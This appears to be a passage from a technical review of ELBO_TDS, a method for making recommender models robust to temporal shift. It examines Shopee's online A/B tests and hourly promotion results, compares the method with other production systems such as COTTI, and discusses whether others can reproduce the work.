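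The contrastive model achieved about half of ELBO_TDS's gain in both AUC measures, so some of the benefit comes from self-supervised training in general. The large test did not include augmentation on its own or any of the invariant methods, so the 13-day data is the only Shopee evidence on those.

### The two-week online test

Zhu and colleagues then tested ELBO_TDS in two stages of Shopee's search system. The coarse-ranking stage narrows millions of products to thousands, and the ranking stage narrows those to hundreds. For two weeks, 10% of traffic used ELBO_TDS in both stages and another 10% used ERM. Sales value per user was 2.33% higher with ELBO_TDS, and human ratings of relevance and user experience were 0.2% better. Shopee then deployed it fully.

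After the launch, Zhu and colleagues tested the stages separately. The method raised sales value per user by 0.6% when used only for coarse ranking and by 2% when used only for ranking. The larger gain from ranking is plausible because that later stage more directly affects what a shopper sees.

They give neither a confidence interval nor the number of users. Spending varies widely between people, since most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. Suppose each group had a million users and the standard deviation of their spending was five times the average. The standard error of the relative difference would be $5\sqrt{2/10^6}$, or about 0.7%, and the 95% interval would run from 0.9% to 3.7%. A tenth of Shopee's search traffic may well include more people than that, so a real improvement is likely, though its size is much less certain.

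The test also included a large one-day sale. Suppose the sale brought in 20% of the two weeks' revenue, and ELBO_TDS raised revenue by 1% on the other days. To produce the overall figure, ELBO_TDS would have had to raise revenue by about 7.7% on the day of the sale, and two weeks without a sale would show a gain of only 1%. Zhu and colleagues write that the method was consistently better but don't give its effect on sales by day. Taobao runs promotions frequently, so a test period that includes a sale may still be representative of a shopping site, but the annual benefit depends on how often such days occur.

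### Hour by hour through a promotion

Zhu and colleagues used the sale to observe an abrupt shift. Beforehand, shoppers clicked and filled their carts but postponed buying. Purchases surged on the day of the sale, and all activity fell afterwards. Throughout the three days, they tested predictions for the next hour. ERM's AUC and GAUC fell sharply when the sale began and recovered later that day, while ELBO_TDS had only a small dip at midnight.

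This is compatible with the argument that altered copies can't teach a model how discounts affect purchases, because AUC and GAUC measure only ranking. When shoppers postpone purchases, recent purchase rates become a poor guide to what they will buy in the sale. A model that has learned to rely less on those rates should rank products better, even if it underestimates how many people will buy.

Shopee's ranking formula tolerates that kind of underestimate. It scores each product by

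$$S=S'(1+\lambda\cdot\text{price}),\qquad S'=S_{\text{click}}^{\gamma_1}\,S_{\text{purchase}}^{\gamma_2},$$

where $S_{\text{click}}$ and $S_{\text{purchase}}$ are the model's predictions and the other symbols are tuned constants. If every purchase prediction is too low by the same factor, every *S* shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. An advertising system that bases its bids on the predictions has no such protection, so an operator would first need to check the method's probabilities against actual purchases during a sale.

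Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method copes with sudden shifts without frequent retraining. They note that platforms usually switch from daily to hourly updates during such sales, but they don't make clear how often each model was updated in this test. A test of that claim would compare ELBO_TDS updated daily with ERM updated hourly. The curves also cover only one promotion. Even so, they are the most direct evidence that the method helps with temporal shift in particular.

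### Other production tests

Three months before the revised ELBO_TDS paper, Wang and colleagues reported that their separate browsing and prediction networks raised sales value per user by 1.75% and advertising revenue by 1.53% in an online test on Shopee's homepage search. In the 28-day offline test, the method's purchase AUC was 0.0074 higher than that of ordinary incremental training.

The method achieves these gains, which are similar in size to those of ELBO_TDS, without simulating shift or penalising variation between periods. Its daily training takes about twice as long as updating the browsing network alone, and it has roughly twice as many weights outside the embeddings. Wang and colleagues didn't include ELBO_TDS in their offline comparison, so it is unclear which method is better or whether combining them would add their gains together.

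The closest comparison from another company comes from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *COTTI*, describe a system built for promotions. Like ELBO_TDS, it pulls different views of the same user together, but the views are the user's real histories from ordinary and promotional periods. It also gives promotional examples less weight when they are far from the user's past interests. Finally, when serving predictions, it raises each product's score by

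$$\alpha(t)\,\tanh(\beta U),$$

where $\alpha(t)$ peaks at the announced centre of the event and *U* measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

In a ten-day online test, the conversion rate rose by 3.14% and revenue per thousand impressions by 2.68% over HDR, Chan and colleagues' method for reusing data from earlier promotions. HDR is a harder baseline than ERM for handling sales, so this is a strong result for event-specific methods.

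In offline tests, most of the improvement came from the adjustment at serving time. TEN, an earlier model that also aligns representations across periods, had an AUC of 0.8101. Adding the adjustment raised it to 0.8123, and the full system reached 0.8127, so the new training method contributed little beyond what TEN already had. Some of the adjustment's effect may come from raising scores in hours when more people buy, which can increase overall AUC without changing the order of products within a request.

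Huang and colleagues also found that the system recalled fewer of the purchases that users made in categories new to them. The weighting is a likely reason. With the reported setting, an example two standard deviations further from a user's past interests gets about one twentieth of the weight, even if the user bought the item. This can neglect customers such as a traveller who usually books economy flights but buys a luxury hotel package in a sale. Any method that favours stable preferences could have the same effect, and Zhu and colleagues don't report results for purchases in new categories.

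Another option is to give the model more information about time. *T-RoPE* (2026) changes how a recommender encodes the timing of past actions. It had the best results on all five public datasets tested, and it helped more where the data had more temporal structure. Those tests used leave-one-out splits, so they don't show how much the method would improve next-day predictions.

### Whether others can check the result

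Zhu and colleagues have released their code and the 13-day dataset, but no independent reproduction appears to have been published. The release has one file per day and labels each field as categorical, numerical or sequential. The numerical bins are in order, so other researchers can apply the same alterations.

But they can't see what each field means, which makes it hard to build environments around discounts or other known causes of change. The items in each 12-row session are also a random sample, according to the documentation, so a GAUC computed on these sessions may differ from one computed on the full lists that shoppers saw.

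Using only the released files, a researcher could train ERM and ELBO_TDS on both a shuffled split and the chronological one. If ELBO_TDS led ERM by the same margin on both, its objective would be a good general regulariser with no special connection to time. A larger lead on the chronological split would be evidence that the objective makes the model more robust to temporal shift.
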